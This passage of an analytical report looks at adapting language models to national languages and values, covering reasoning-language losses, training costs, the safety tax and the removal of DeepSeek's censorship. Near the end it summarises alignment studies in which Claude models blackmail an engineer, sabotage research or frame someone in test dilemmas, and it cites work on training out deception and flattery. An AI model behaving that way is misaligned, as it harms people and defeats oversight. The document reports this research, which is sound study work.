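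The choice of baseline can even make a loss look like a gain. Their Swahili model, reasoning in Swahili, scored 67.0 on Swahili tests, 29 points more than the copy of Qwen trained only on English examples, which scored 38.0. Most of that gain came from training on Swahili questions and answers. The English-pivoted twin was also trained on these, and it scored 70.5, 3.5 points more than the model that reasoned in Swahili. *ReasonXL* (2026) reports that training on 2.5 million traces per language changed the reasoning language while largely preserving performance. But as Lasbordes and colleagues point out, it compared its models with the original one, so gains from the extra training may have hidden a loss from native reasoning.

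Small gaps may also be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Greek model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The best of their 15 versions scored 76.5, compared with 77.2 for the original model, so any loss from reasoning in Greek was too small to detect. If training varies as much elsewhere, a gap of 2 or 3 points in a single language is equally uncertain. The average gap in Lasbordes and colleagues' experiment is more credible because it was in the same direction in all five languages.

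Dobler and colleagues have the broadest newer estimate, covering 11 languages and nine models of up to 8 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on puzzles, models rewarded for reasoning in English scored higher than those rewarded for reasoning in the native language. The average gap was 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, and was clearly larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

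They also found that the post-trained Qwen3-8B lost about 14 points on hard mathematics even when the reward favoured English reasoning, so this loss had little to do with the language of the trace. Training on English questions mostly prevented it, and training on a mix of 11 languages with a smaller share of English was less effective. As with replay in continued pretraining, a developer who wants the model to reason in the local language should probably keep a good number of English questions in the training data.

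### How much is due to scarce data?

The French results give a rough estimate for hard problems. With little training data, reasoning in French lowered AIME scores by about 17 points. With 10 billion tokens, the loss was 7 points, and the layer swap reduced it to just under 4. On these figures, about three-fifths of the original loss came from a shortage of French reasoning examples, and about a fifth remained after both remedies. These shares are approximate because the 17 and the 7 come from separate experiments and AIME has only 60 questions.

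In Swahili, the loss was still 12 points after the same amount of training, and 9 after the swap. Qwen probably had little Swahili even in its pretraining data. Lasbordes and colleagues also gave their native models the same tests in English, while the models continued to reason in their own languages. The Swahili model's average rose from 67.0 to 72.4, but the French model's rose only from 72.4 to 73.8. Much of the difficulty in Swahili is therefore in understanding the question, and reasoning in English doesn't fully solve that.

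Continued pretraining can help a model reason accurately in a local language. Lundin and colleagues started with a Qwen3-14B that other researchers had trained further on 20 African languages. After fine-tuning on about 2,300 Swahili problems and reinforcement learning, it solved 79.2% of a set of school arithmetic problems while reasoning in Swahili. The same training brought the ordinary Qwen3-14B to about 66%. An earlier attempt they cite kept a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 reasoning in Swahili but cut its accuracy from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

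Scarce data is only part of the explanation. In *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) translated about 7,200 English solutions to school arithmetic problems, keeping the steps and equations the same. They fine-tuned copies of the pretrained-only Qwen3-4B on either the English or the translated solutions, then tested them on harder problems.

| Language of the questions | English solutions | Translated solutions |
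|---|---|---|
| Korean | 35.2 | 25.6 |
| Chinese | 44.4 | 35.2 |
| German | 32.0 | 32.4 |

Both copies of the training data had the same number of examples with the same content, but the copy with translated solutions led to scores 9 or 10 points lower in Korean and Chinese. There was no clear difference in German, or in any of the three languages with a Gemma model. Each score is based on 125 problems and two training runs.

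Chinese is the hardest case to explain by a scarcity of training data. Alibaba presumably trained Qwen on a great deal of Chinese, but reasoning natively in Chinese still lowered its AIME score by 5 points in Lasbordes and colleagues' experiment, and the layer swap recovered little of that. Either Qwen has seen much less reasoning in Chinese than ordinary Chinese text, or its middle layers are biased toward English in a way that more Chinese examples would not change.

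Even if accuracy were equal, reasoning in the local language could take more computing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models they tested. A Greek reasoning trace with the same number of words as an English one therefore takes more than twice as much computing to generate and reaches a fixed token limit sooner. Adding vocabulary could reduce the number of tokens, but it would bring back the risks that Evon's developers encountered.

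## Do stronger multilingual base models make heavy localization unnecessary?

A developer can avoid much of this loss by training less if the base model already handles the language well. Open-weight models have improved so quickly, at least in Japanese, that a new one without localization can match an older one that a national team spent months adapting.

### New base models against older localized ones

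The table gives average scores on the ten Japanese tests for small pretrained-only models, as the Swallow Project reported them in mid-2025.

| Model | Release | Localized for Japanese | Japanese average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | no | 0.500 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | no | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | April 2025 | no | 0.551 |
| Gemma-2-Llama Swallow 9B | May 2025 | yes | 0.558 |
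| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.5 | June 2025 | yes | 0.543 |

The Swallow team's continued pretraining raised Gemma 2 9B's average score by 5.8 points. But three weeks before the team released the resulting model, Alibaba released Qwen3-8B-Base, which came within 0.7 points of it. A team that had waited ten months for Qwen3 and used it unchanged would have reached nearly the same average without the extra training. At the smallest size, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.423, compared with 0.421 for the localized Gemma 2 2B, which has about 50% more weights.

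Finished assistants show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. The Swallow Project reports that Google's unlocalized Gemma 3 12B scored 0.821 on the Japanese dialogue test, compared with 0.749 and 0.759 for the two larger Gemma 2 models that the project had localized. Similarly, *Qwen3 Japanese Performance* reports that the developer Shisa.AI's Japanese model, built on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, averaged 8.39 out of 10 on four tests graded by a language model, while the unlocalized Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 8.36.

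All these comparisons are between an older base model that was localized and a newer one that was not. Localizing the newer model can improve it too, as the Swallow team's work on Qwen3 in 2026 showed. In the cases above, localization improved a model roughly as much as one new generation of base models did, but that gain doesn't last long if the next generation arrives before the team has finished.

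In May 2026 the Swallow Project added two newer model families, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, to its leaderboard and stopped evaluating Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Every Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 entry is a post-trained model, and none of the Swallow models on the leaderboard is built on either family, so the 2025 comparison has no exact successor yet. By August, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba had released more open models with about 30 billion weights, according to *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* (村田, 2026), an article on why models of that size are popular.

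### Which abilities need local text

Two models with the same average score can be good at different things. Qwen3-8B-Base did better than Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B in mathematics, academic subjects and programming, but worse on Japanese common sense, encyclopedia questions and translation in both directions.

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2025) tested whether abilities divide this way in general. Earlier work could not settle this because the 15 reports surveyed in the paper used only 2.5 benchmarks on average, and none tested programming. The study ran 35 pretrained-only models through 19 tests in Japanese and English. Fifteen were English-centred models with continued pretraining in Japanese, five were trained from scratch mainly on Japanese, and the other 15 were English or multilingual models.

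They looked for patterns in the scores of existing models and trained none of their own. On tests that exist in both languages, a model's English score strongly predicted its Japanese score. The correlation was 0.98 for programming, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.91 for academic subjects, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Scores on a quiz about Japan correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests, and scores for translation into Japanese had almost no correlation with them.

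They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain most of the variation in the scores. The first factor, general ability, accounted for 65.2% of the variation. The second, mainly knowledge about Japan and translation into Japanese, accounted for 15.4%. The third, arithmetic and programming in both languages, accounted for 7.0%.

To find out where the factors come from, they gave each model a training budget per language:

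budget for a language = number of weights × training tokens in that language

General ability rose with the logarithm of the English budget (a correlation of 0.916). The Japanese factor was only weakly correlated with the English budget (0.164) but rose with the Japanese one (0.779). Saito and colleagues found similar factors when they left out the 15 models with continued pretraining, so the division between the factors doesn't depend on how a model learned Japanese.

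On this evidence, developers have reason to add Japanese text to improve a model's knowledge of Japan, but little reason to add it for better programming or arithmetic in Japanese. Results from the 2026 Swallow models are consistent with this. Besides gaining Japanese knowledge, the two larger Qwen3 versions scored 7.3 and 2.6 points higher than Alibaba's assistants in translation into Japanese.

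The study is limited because it compares existing models, and teams that did more Japanese training may have differed in other ways too. Its Japanese tests of programming, arithmetic and academic subjects are translated from English, which must favour skills that carry over between languages. If anything, a strong correlation suggests that localization can harm those skills in Japanese too, since a model that loses programming ability in English will probably lose it in Japanese.

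### Is local knowledge cheaper to add than to build in?

In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda compared four localized Japanese models with the models they were built from. The table shows percentage scores before and after localization. The two right-hand columns show results from quizzes about Japan.

| Localized model | Arithmetic in Japanese | Academic questions in Japanese | NIILC | JAQKET |
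|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.5 | 53.2 → 60.0 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 30.7 → 58.3 | 27.5 → 65.5 |
| rinna's Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B | 82.4 → 84.0 | 51.0 → 64.9 | 35.4 → 32.3 | 48.4 → 51.2 |
| ABEJA's Qwen2.5 32B | 76.0 → 32.8 | 61.2 → 58.1 | 26.8 → 42.5 | 49.9 → 70.5 |
| ELYZA's Shortcut, on Qwen2.5 32B | 76.0 → 69.2 | 61.2 → 62.9 | 26.8 → 36.2 | 49.9 → 61.7 |

Three of the four gained a good deal of knowledge about Japan. The exception is rinna's model, which had far less continued pretraining than ABEJA's. (rinna's row also starts from a pretrained-only model, so its gain on academic questions includes the benefit of becoming an assistant.)

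ABEJA's model fell 43 points on Japanese arithmetic but solved 90.8% of the same problems in English, slightly more than before. It can clearly still do the arithmetic, so catastrophic forgetting doesn't seem to explain the drop. Perhaps it wrote its Japanese answers in a form that the grading program could not read. ELYZA's model fell by 25.6 points in English and only 6.8 in Japanese, which is harder to explain without a real loss of ability.

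Takase and Honda also plotted scores on the tests of Japanese culture against each model's Japanese training budget. Scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget by the same factor. The localized models lay near the same line as models built from scratch. Takase and Honda conclude that continued pretraining is no more efficient than training from scratch, even for cultural knowledge.

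That conclusion depends on whether one counts the money Alibaba spent training Qwen. A team that starts from Qwen pays the full cost of teaching the model about Japan, but gets the mathematics, programming and English for free. A team that starts from scratch has to pay for those too. The line also fits loosely, accounting for 57% of the variation in scores.

The finding does help explain why better base models haven't closed the gap in local knowledge. Takase and Honda had each base model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages to gauge what its developer had trained it on. English made up a far larger share of the passages than it does of web pages, where its share is about 40%. Developers who keep adding mostly English text will keep raising mathematics scores without adding much about Japan. Sarashina2.2, a Japanese assistant with only 3 billion weights,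 scored 52.0 on NIILC, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 assistant, with ten times as many, scored 26.8.

### Languages with less text

A model can apply skills learned in English to another language only if it understands the question. Japanese users can rely on this, but speakers of smaller languages often can't. Takase and Honda's scores on the same 250 school arithmetic problems show how much this changed between two generations of Qwen, with Gemma 3 included for comparison.

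| Language | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.2 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Thai | 69.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Telugu | 58.0 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Bengali | 82.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Swahili | 56.8 | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| Japanese | 76.0 | 77.6 | 75.6 |

Telugu scores improved by 26 points with no Indian developer involved. Both newer models score lower in Japanese than in Telugu, which is strange because Japanese has so much more text. Something about the Japanese version of the test probably lowers scores. Swahili scores depend heavily on the base model, with Gemma ten points ahead of Qwen. For a government with little money, testing several base models in its own language may be the cheapest form of localization.

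School arithmetic requires only a limited command of a language, though. Heavy training still helps with languages that the base model handles badly, such as Tamil for Nemotron and Swahili for Qwen3-14B. Sailor2's training did not raise exam scores in Vietnamese, which its base model, Qwen2.5, already handled well.

### Three routes and their prices

National developers now have three main choices: post-training alone, continued pretraining with a large share of replay, or training from scratch. These use such different amounts of text that even a rough estimate shows clear differences in price. Training takes about 6 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations, the approximation Saito and colleagues used for their budgets. According to Okazaki's slides, the standard price of ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public supercomputer, is 3,300 yen an hour for a node with eight NVIDIA H200 processors. If the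 processors reach 40% of their peak speed, the prices for a model with 8 to 9 billion weights are as follows.

| Route | Example of the amount | Tokens | Node-hours | Price in yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | LLM-jp-4 8B's fine-tuning data | 5.4 billion | 24 | 80,000 |
| Continued pretraining | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 209.7 billion | 890 | 2.9 million |
| From scratch | LLM-jp-4 8B | 11.74 trillion | 52,000 | 170 million |

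These estimates cover a single successful pass through the data. They leave out salaries, failed runs, text preparation and reinforcement learning, which together could easily cost more than the training itself, especially on the first route. But the ratios should be about right. Continued pretraining costs nearly 40 times as much as fine-tuning, and starting from scratch costs almost 60 times as much as continued pretraining. At 150 yen to the dollar, starting from scratch costs about $1.1 million, and this rises in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of tokens.

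**Post-training alone** suits a language that the base model already knows. It was enough to make models reason in Greek. For Swedish journalism, LoRA on newspaper text, a very light kind of continued pretraining, was enough. Neither result involved adding much knowledge of the country, which Saito and colleagues would expect these models to lack.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI has used two of the routes. It made its Namazu models by applying its own post-training to open models. For a smaller successor in November 2026, it went back to continued pretraining, starting from the pretrained-only version of Nemotron 3 Nano. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), the new model had a higher average score across 25 tests than NVIDIA's own assistant of that size and one four times as large. It improved most at web research and answering from long documents, and little on questions it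 had to answer from memory.

That last result seems to conflict with the idea that continued pretraining mainly adds knowledge. But Sakana's memory tests include general factual and medical questions, so they are a poor measure of what the model learned about Japan. The company was also targeting office work, where a model can look things up. If users always have a search tool, the local facts stored in the model matter less, which weakens one of the best reasons for heavy localization.

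The Swallow team still uses continued pretraining with replay. More than half of the total in the table went to replay and reasoning examples. These are harder to leave out with a stronger base model, because it has more capability to lose and ordinary web text is further below its level. The team's experience with Llama 3.3's programming ability was an early example.

LLM-jp, a research community led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), trains its models from scratch, as do India's Sarvam, for its larger models, and South Korea's national programme. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* (2026) reports that the 32B-A3B model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a Japanese dialogue test, ahead of gpt-oss-20b at 7.33 and GPT-4o at 7.29. According to a summary from ABCI, NII pretrained the models on 11.74 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned them on answers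 to about 1.3 million requests and about 150,000 preference examples.

Dialogue scores overstate how capable LLM-jp-4 is. The company Third Intelligence, which trained LLM-jp-4 further, ran a broader comparison for *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*. These are its results for the original LLM-jp-4 and two unlocalized foreign models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | Qwen3 30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b |
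|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions, Japanese | 67.6 | 75.5 | 68.9 |
| Academic questions, English | 69.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| Dialogue, Japanese | 92.7 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| Dialogue, English | 92.2 | 93.0 | 89.0 |

On Japanese academic questions, the national model scored eight points lower than a Qwen model of about the same size from the previous year. But on JEMHopQA, a quiz based on the Japanese Wikipedia, it scored 63.9 to gpt-oss-20b's 47.4. These models, released after Saito and colleagues' study, show the same division between general ability and local knowledge.

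NII has since improved the series by post-training alone. *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), NII's September announcement of version 4.1, reports better mathematics, science and instruction following, along with tool calls and shorter answers. Owning the whole process also means NII can replay the original training text if it trains the model further, whereas a team working with Qwen has to find a substitute.

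Whether that independence is worth the trade-offs is partly a political judgment. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) argues that most countries do better by choosing which parts to build and relying on trusted partners for the rest. It doesn't compare models, but the scores above give its argument some support where the goal is general ability.

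### What lighter training leaves in place

Lighter training preserves more of a base model's abilities, and probably more of its judgments too. Suppose the invented family ministry's developers find that a new foreign model already writes their language fluently. They skip continued pretraining and fine-tune it on a few thousand answers about ageing parents. The model remains as good at mathematics, but it may also give the same advice as before on subjects the examples didn't cover, such as whether to take a job far from home.

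Continued pretraining might have changed that advice, but not necessarily in a way the ministry would like. Saito and colleagues did not test values, but they warn that a model trained on local text is likely to absorb local stereotypes and prejudices, perhaps unavoidably. A developer who leaves out the local text avoids these, but also loses whatever the text might have taught the model about how people in the country think about family, work or religion.

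Better base models also make a deep value change harder to justify. A team that needed 100 billion tokens to teach a model Japanese could add text chosen for its values to the same run with little extra compute. If the model already handles Japanese well, the team would have to justify the whole run by the change in values alone. If deep change does need heavy training, as the second link in the argument assumes, better base models make it less likely, even if developers are no more worried about losing capability. The foreign defaults would then survive because the model was good enough to use without heavy retraining.

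Building a model from scratch avoids foreign weights, but the training data still includes foreign text. Of the 19.5 trillion tokens that NII collected for LLM-jp-4's pretraining, about 91% were English and less than 4% Japanese. NII adjusted the shares before training, so Japanese may have made up a larger share of what the model was trained on. Even so, a country that builds its own model to avoid another country's judgments will have trouble finding enough of its own text to train it on.

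## Does changing a model's values cost as much as changing its language?

Sailor2 lost 29% of its English score when its developers taught it to write Thai, Khmer and Lao. Changing a model's judgment, such as its view of family duty, is a different task and does different damage. The second link in the argument nevertheless assumes that deep value change needs training as heavy as the training that causes losses like Sailor2's.

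### What each kind of training has to change

| | Adding a language | Changing judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | mostly web pages, with replayed English, mathematics and code | example conversations, or documents about how the model should behave |
| Usual amount | tens of billions to over a trillion tokens | 1,000 examples to about 350 million tokens |
| What the model has to learn | words, grammar and local facts | which of several answers it can already write should come first |
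| Weights most at risk | output rows of unused tokens, and middle layers | probably the body of the network |

The last entry for judgments is an inference from Han and colleagues' runs on English instructions, in which the damage moved from the output embeddings to the body of the network. Nobody has mapped where the damage occurs when a model's values are changed.

The invented ministry's model gives an idea of how small the second kind of change can be. On duty to parents, its answers are 20% supportive, and the ministry wants 90%. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL divergence from the original model is

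0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.1

for each answer. Compare this with Llama 2 learning Basque. Training on Basque alone cut its perplexity from 23.64 to 3.58, a change of ln(23.64/3.58), or about 1.9, for each token. Over an answer of 200 tokens, that comes to about 380. The two figures are not quite the same quantity, but they differ by a factor of more than 300.

A language also takes up more of a model's storage capacity than a value does. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 8 billion weights can hold 16 to 32 billion bits. Names, dates and idioms from 100 billion tokens of Japanese could fill a good part of that, while a preference about care homes needs very little.

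The forgetting measured after language training therefore includes losses that value training need not cause, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how much capability value training would remove. Scaling the estimate down by the number of tokens does not work either, because value training can harm a model in other ways, and a thousand badly chosen examples can be enough to do so.

### The alignment tax

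An alignment tax is the capability a model loses through training for good behaviour. Researchers call it a safety tax when the training is about refusing harmful requests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to image classifiers, which became less accurate on ordinary pictures when developers trained them to resist deliberately misleading ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax in language models, in 2021. The survey also cites Lin and colleagues, who later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

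The survey's definition has the loss follow "inevitably" from fine-tuning on safety data, which would settle the matter in advance. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a more useful one. Let J(θ₀) be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards. Then

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

so the tax is zero if reasoning holds steady or improves.

By that measure, the tax can be very large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025; a different team from *Chat Vector*'s) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from one of Alibaba's Qwen assistants. They used two sets of examples of refusing harmful requests, training on 1,000 examples in five passes. In the DirectRefusal set, every example has the same short line of thought followed by a flat refusal. In the SafeChain set, the examples contain long reasoning from a distilled DeepSeek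 model. The table shows percentages.

| | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight GPUs, about 1.3 GPU-hours, compared with about 35,100 for Evon's continued pretraining. The DirectRefusal model lost 31 points and was worse at mathematics and science than the assistant it was trained from.

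The SafeChain loss is less certain. On GPQA, the loss is 14 questions out of 198, which is within the rough margin of error for two independent scores, and this version of AIME has only 30 questions. But the scores fell on all three tests.

On GPQA, a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size lost only one point after training on SafeChain, but 15 after training on DirectRefusal. A close relative of that model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that examples damage capability less when they resemble what the model would write anyway. SafeChain also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third reasoning model, LIMO, lost eight points after training on SafeChain and became no safer.

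Xie and colleagues tested the conjecture on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Before fine-tuning, they had the model itself rephrase the reasoning and answer in each safety example. They kept the original if the new version exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the rephrasing instructions. They then trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rephrased ones, with the same settings. The reasoning average covers GPQA, MATH500, school arithmetic and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

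| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

For DirectRefusal, rewording the examples prevented about three-quarters of the loss but lowered safety by three points. This fits the rough calculation for the ministry. Learning to refuse might need only a small shift in the model's preferences, but imitating another model's wording requires changing its predictions for every token. In further runs, reasoning got worse as Xie and colleagues added more examples in the original wording, and improved as they raised the share of reworded ones.

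Some of the loss was probably not lost skill. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model scored 4.3% after training on R1-ACT in the original wording. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it hit the tests' 5,000-token limit, or because the examples had taught it to think and answer in a set pattern that suits refusals but not chemistry questions.

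The model still lost between 9 and 16 points when trained on the three reworded sets, more than any of the Swallow models lost on the Swallow project's own English averages. Rewording hardly helped with STAR-1.

Other teams later went further in the same direction. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples by steering it towards refusal. This made the smallest Qwen3 safer than reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *SAVeR²* uses a short round of fine-tuning to get the model to reason about safety at all, then picks training prompts of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. RPSA, another method that Xie and colleagues describe, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. It finds them with the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions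 are to each weight, much as the curvatures do in the theory of forgetting.

Safety training is also an imperfect proxy for the ministry's project. It teaches a model to refuse, and a model that learns to refuse too often will do badly on any test. The ministry wants the model to answer fully but reach a different conclusion, and developers could put as much reasoning as they liked in the training examples.

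### Removing DeepSeek's political refusals

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This is closer to what a national developer might want, because the change was political and aimed at fuller answers. The motive was partly commercial. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price, which a financial analyst might well want to know.

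According to a directory entry, TAAFT's *R1 1776*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model on answers that included the reasoning. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects, and human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model card for the full 671-billion-weight version, reports mathematics and reasoning on par with R1.

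The model card for a smaller version, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, reports the numbers. DROP is a reading test that also involves some arithmetic.

| Test | DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | Perplexity's version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of Chinese topics (lower is better) | 80.53 | 0.2 | −80.33 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 | −0.15 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 | −0.12 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
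| DROP | 84.55 | 84.83 | +0.28 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 | +0.3 |

No ability score moved by more than 0.3 points. Perplexity trained on perhaps 40,000 examples, compared with Huang and colleagues' 1,000, yet its model lost far less ability.

The 80.53 in the top row is harder to accept. Naseh and colleagues tested the same distilled Llama and found that it censored about 0.15% of their English prompts. Perplexity also counted evasive and sanitized answers and tested several languages, which may account for part of the gap, but 80.53 seems more like a score for the full R1. If the small model censored little to begin with, removing its censorship was bound to cause little capability loss, and the table is weaker evidence than it appears. Perplexity also describes its version as distilled from R1 1776, so the columns may compare two models with different teachers rather than one model before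 and after retraining. The result for the full R1 avoids both problems, though it also comes from Perplexity, which did the retraining.

In their own experiment, Naseh and colleagues made the opposite change, using 30 examples to add censorship to a Qwen model. Its mathematics score fell by 3.4 points. Together, the two cases suggest that changing a model's political behaviour in either direction need not weaken its reasoning much.

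R1 had presumably learned most of the relevant facts before Perplexity retrained it to stop avoiding them. The retraining may not have changed R1's judgments, since a model can give a full account of a banned subject and still express the same opinions on everything else.

### Cheap because shallow?

The second link could still hold. Perplexity changed the model's behaviour on about 300 topics, which may be a shallow change, and the link only claims that deeper changes reduce capability. On this view, the ministry could get the answers it wants about ageing parents with almost no loss of capability, but the model would lose more if the same principle also had to govern advice about jobs and the marking of essays.

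The best evidence on that point comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared several kinds of training meant to stop older Claude models from misbehaving. They measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where a model acts on its own and has the chance to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

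| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

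About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations nearly the same as the test had little effect. A set of about the same size had a much larger effect when the responses also weighed the ethics of the situation. The advice examples in the last row worked as well as a set 28 times their size, although they were the least like the test because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. They also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

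Claude drafted each of those responses, then revised it using the relevant part of its constitution, the document where Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the revision, misconduct went back up to 19%.

In these experiments, how deeply a model's values changed depended on what the examples contained, not on how many there were. A released model shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. If a model answered every question about ageing parents correctly, the ministry could likewise wrongly conclude that its values had changed deeply.

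Kutasov and colleagues also tried a method closer to continued pretraining. They had Claude write documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained models on this text before the usual fine-tuning. Training on more than 300 million tokens of it reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. A better mixture with more stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters to a developer who has to train for mathematics afterwards.

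Even 350 million tokens is less than a five-hundredth of what AI Singapore used for the third SEA-LION. At the supercomputer prices used earlier, training an 8-billion-weight model once on that much text would cost about 5,000 yen. Writing good documents would cost far more than training on them.

Some results suggest that the change was shallow, however. After the document training, a model still answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. Claude Sonnet 4 had also behaved considerably worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had another name. A national model might likewise give the ministry's view when speaking as its official character and drop it when a user assigns it a different role.

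Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since most of the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* also did worse than the best one, but broad change is still hard even for a company with Anthropic's resources. A ministry with a few thousand approved answers should expect to change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

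It is also unclear how far results about blackmail apply to contested questions. Almost all the pretraining text that discusses blackmail condemns it, so the training could draw on a strong existing tendency. Xie and colleagues suspect that refusals also draw on an existing tendency, because as few as ten examples were enough to produce them. A base model's pretraining data certainly includes claims that children owe their parents care, but it also includes the opposite view, and the original developer may have trained the model to stay neutral. Training it to take one side in every context might require much more than three million tokens, or no more than that provided the examples give reasons.

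### Measuring depth and capability together

Kutasov and colleagues compared rates of misconduct, not scores in mathematics or coding, so their results don't show how much capability a model loses when its values are changed. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which it probably wouldn't have done if they severely damaged the models' other abilities. But Anthropic trains those abilities in the same process and can make up for small losses. A national team that adds value training to a finished foreign model may not be able to.

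OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also found broad effects from rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Behaviour improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and the improvement persisted when testers put the models under pressure. This is good evidence that the training changed the models deeply, but it also leaves open how much capability, if any, they lost.

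Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to measuring both. They had Claude Opus 4.8 act as a researcher and look for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and privacy violations. Claude read the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and tried again. Claude had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving its general ability.

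The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that Claude had not trained towards, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, did less well. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", while Chen and colleagues say more cautiously that the fixes largely preserved capabilities.

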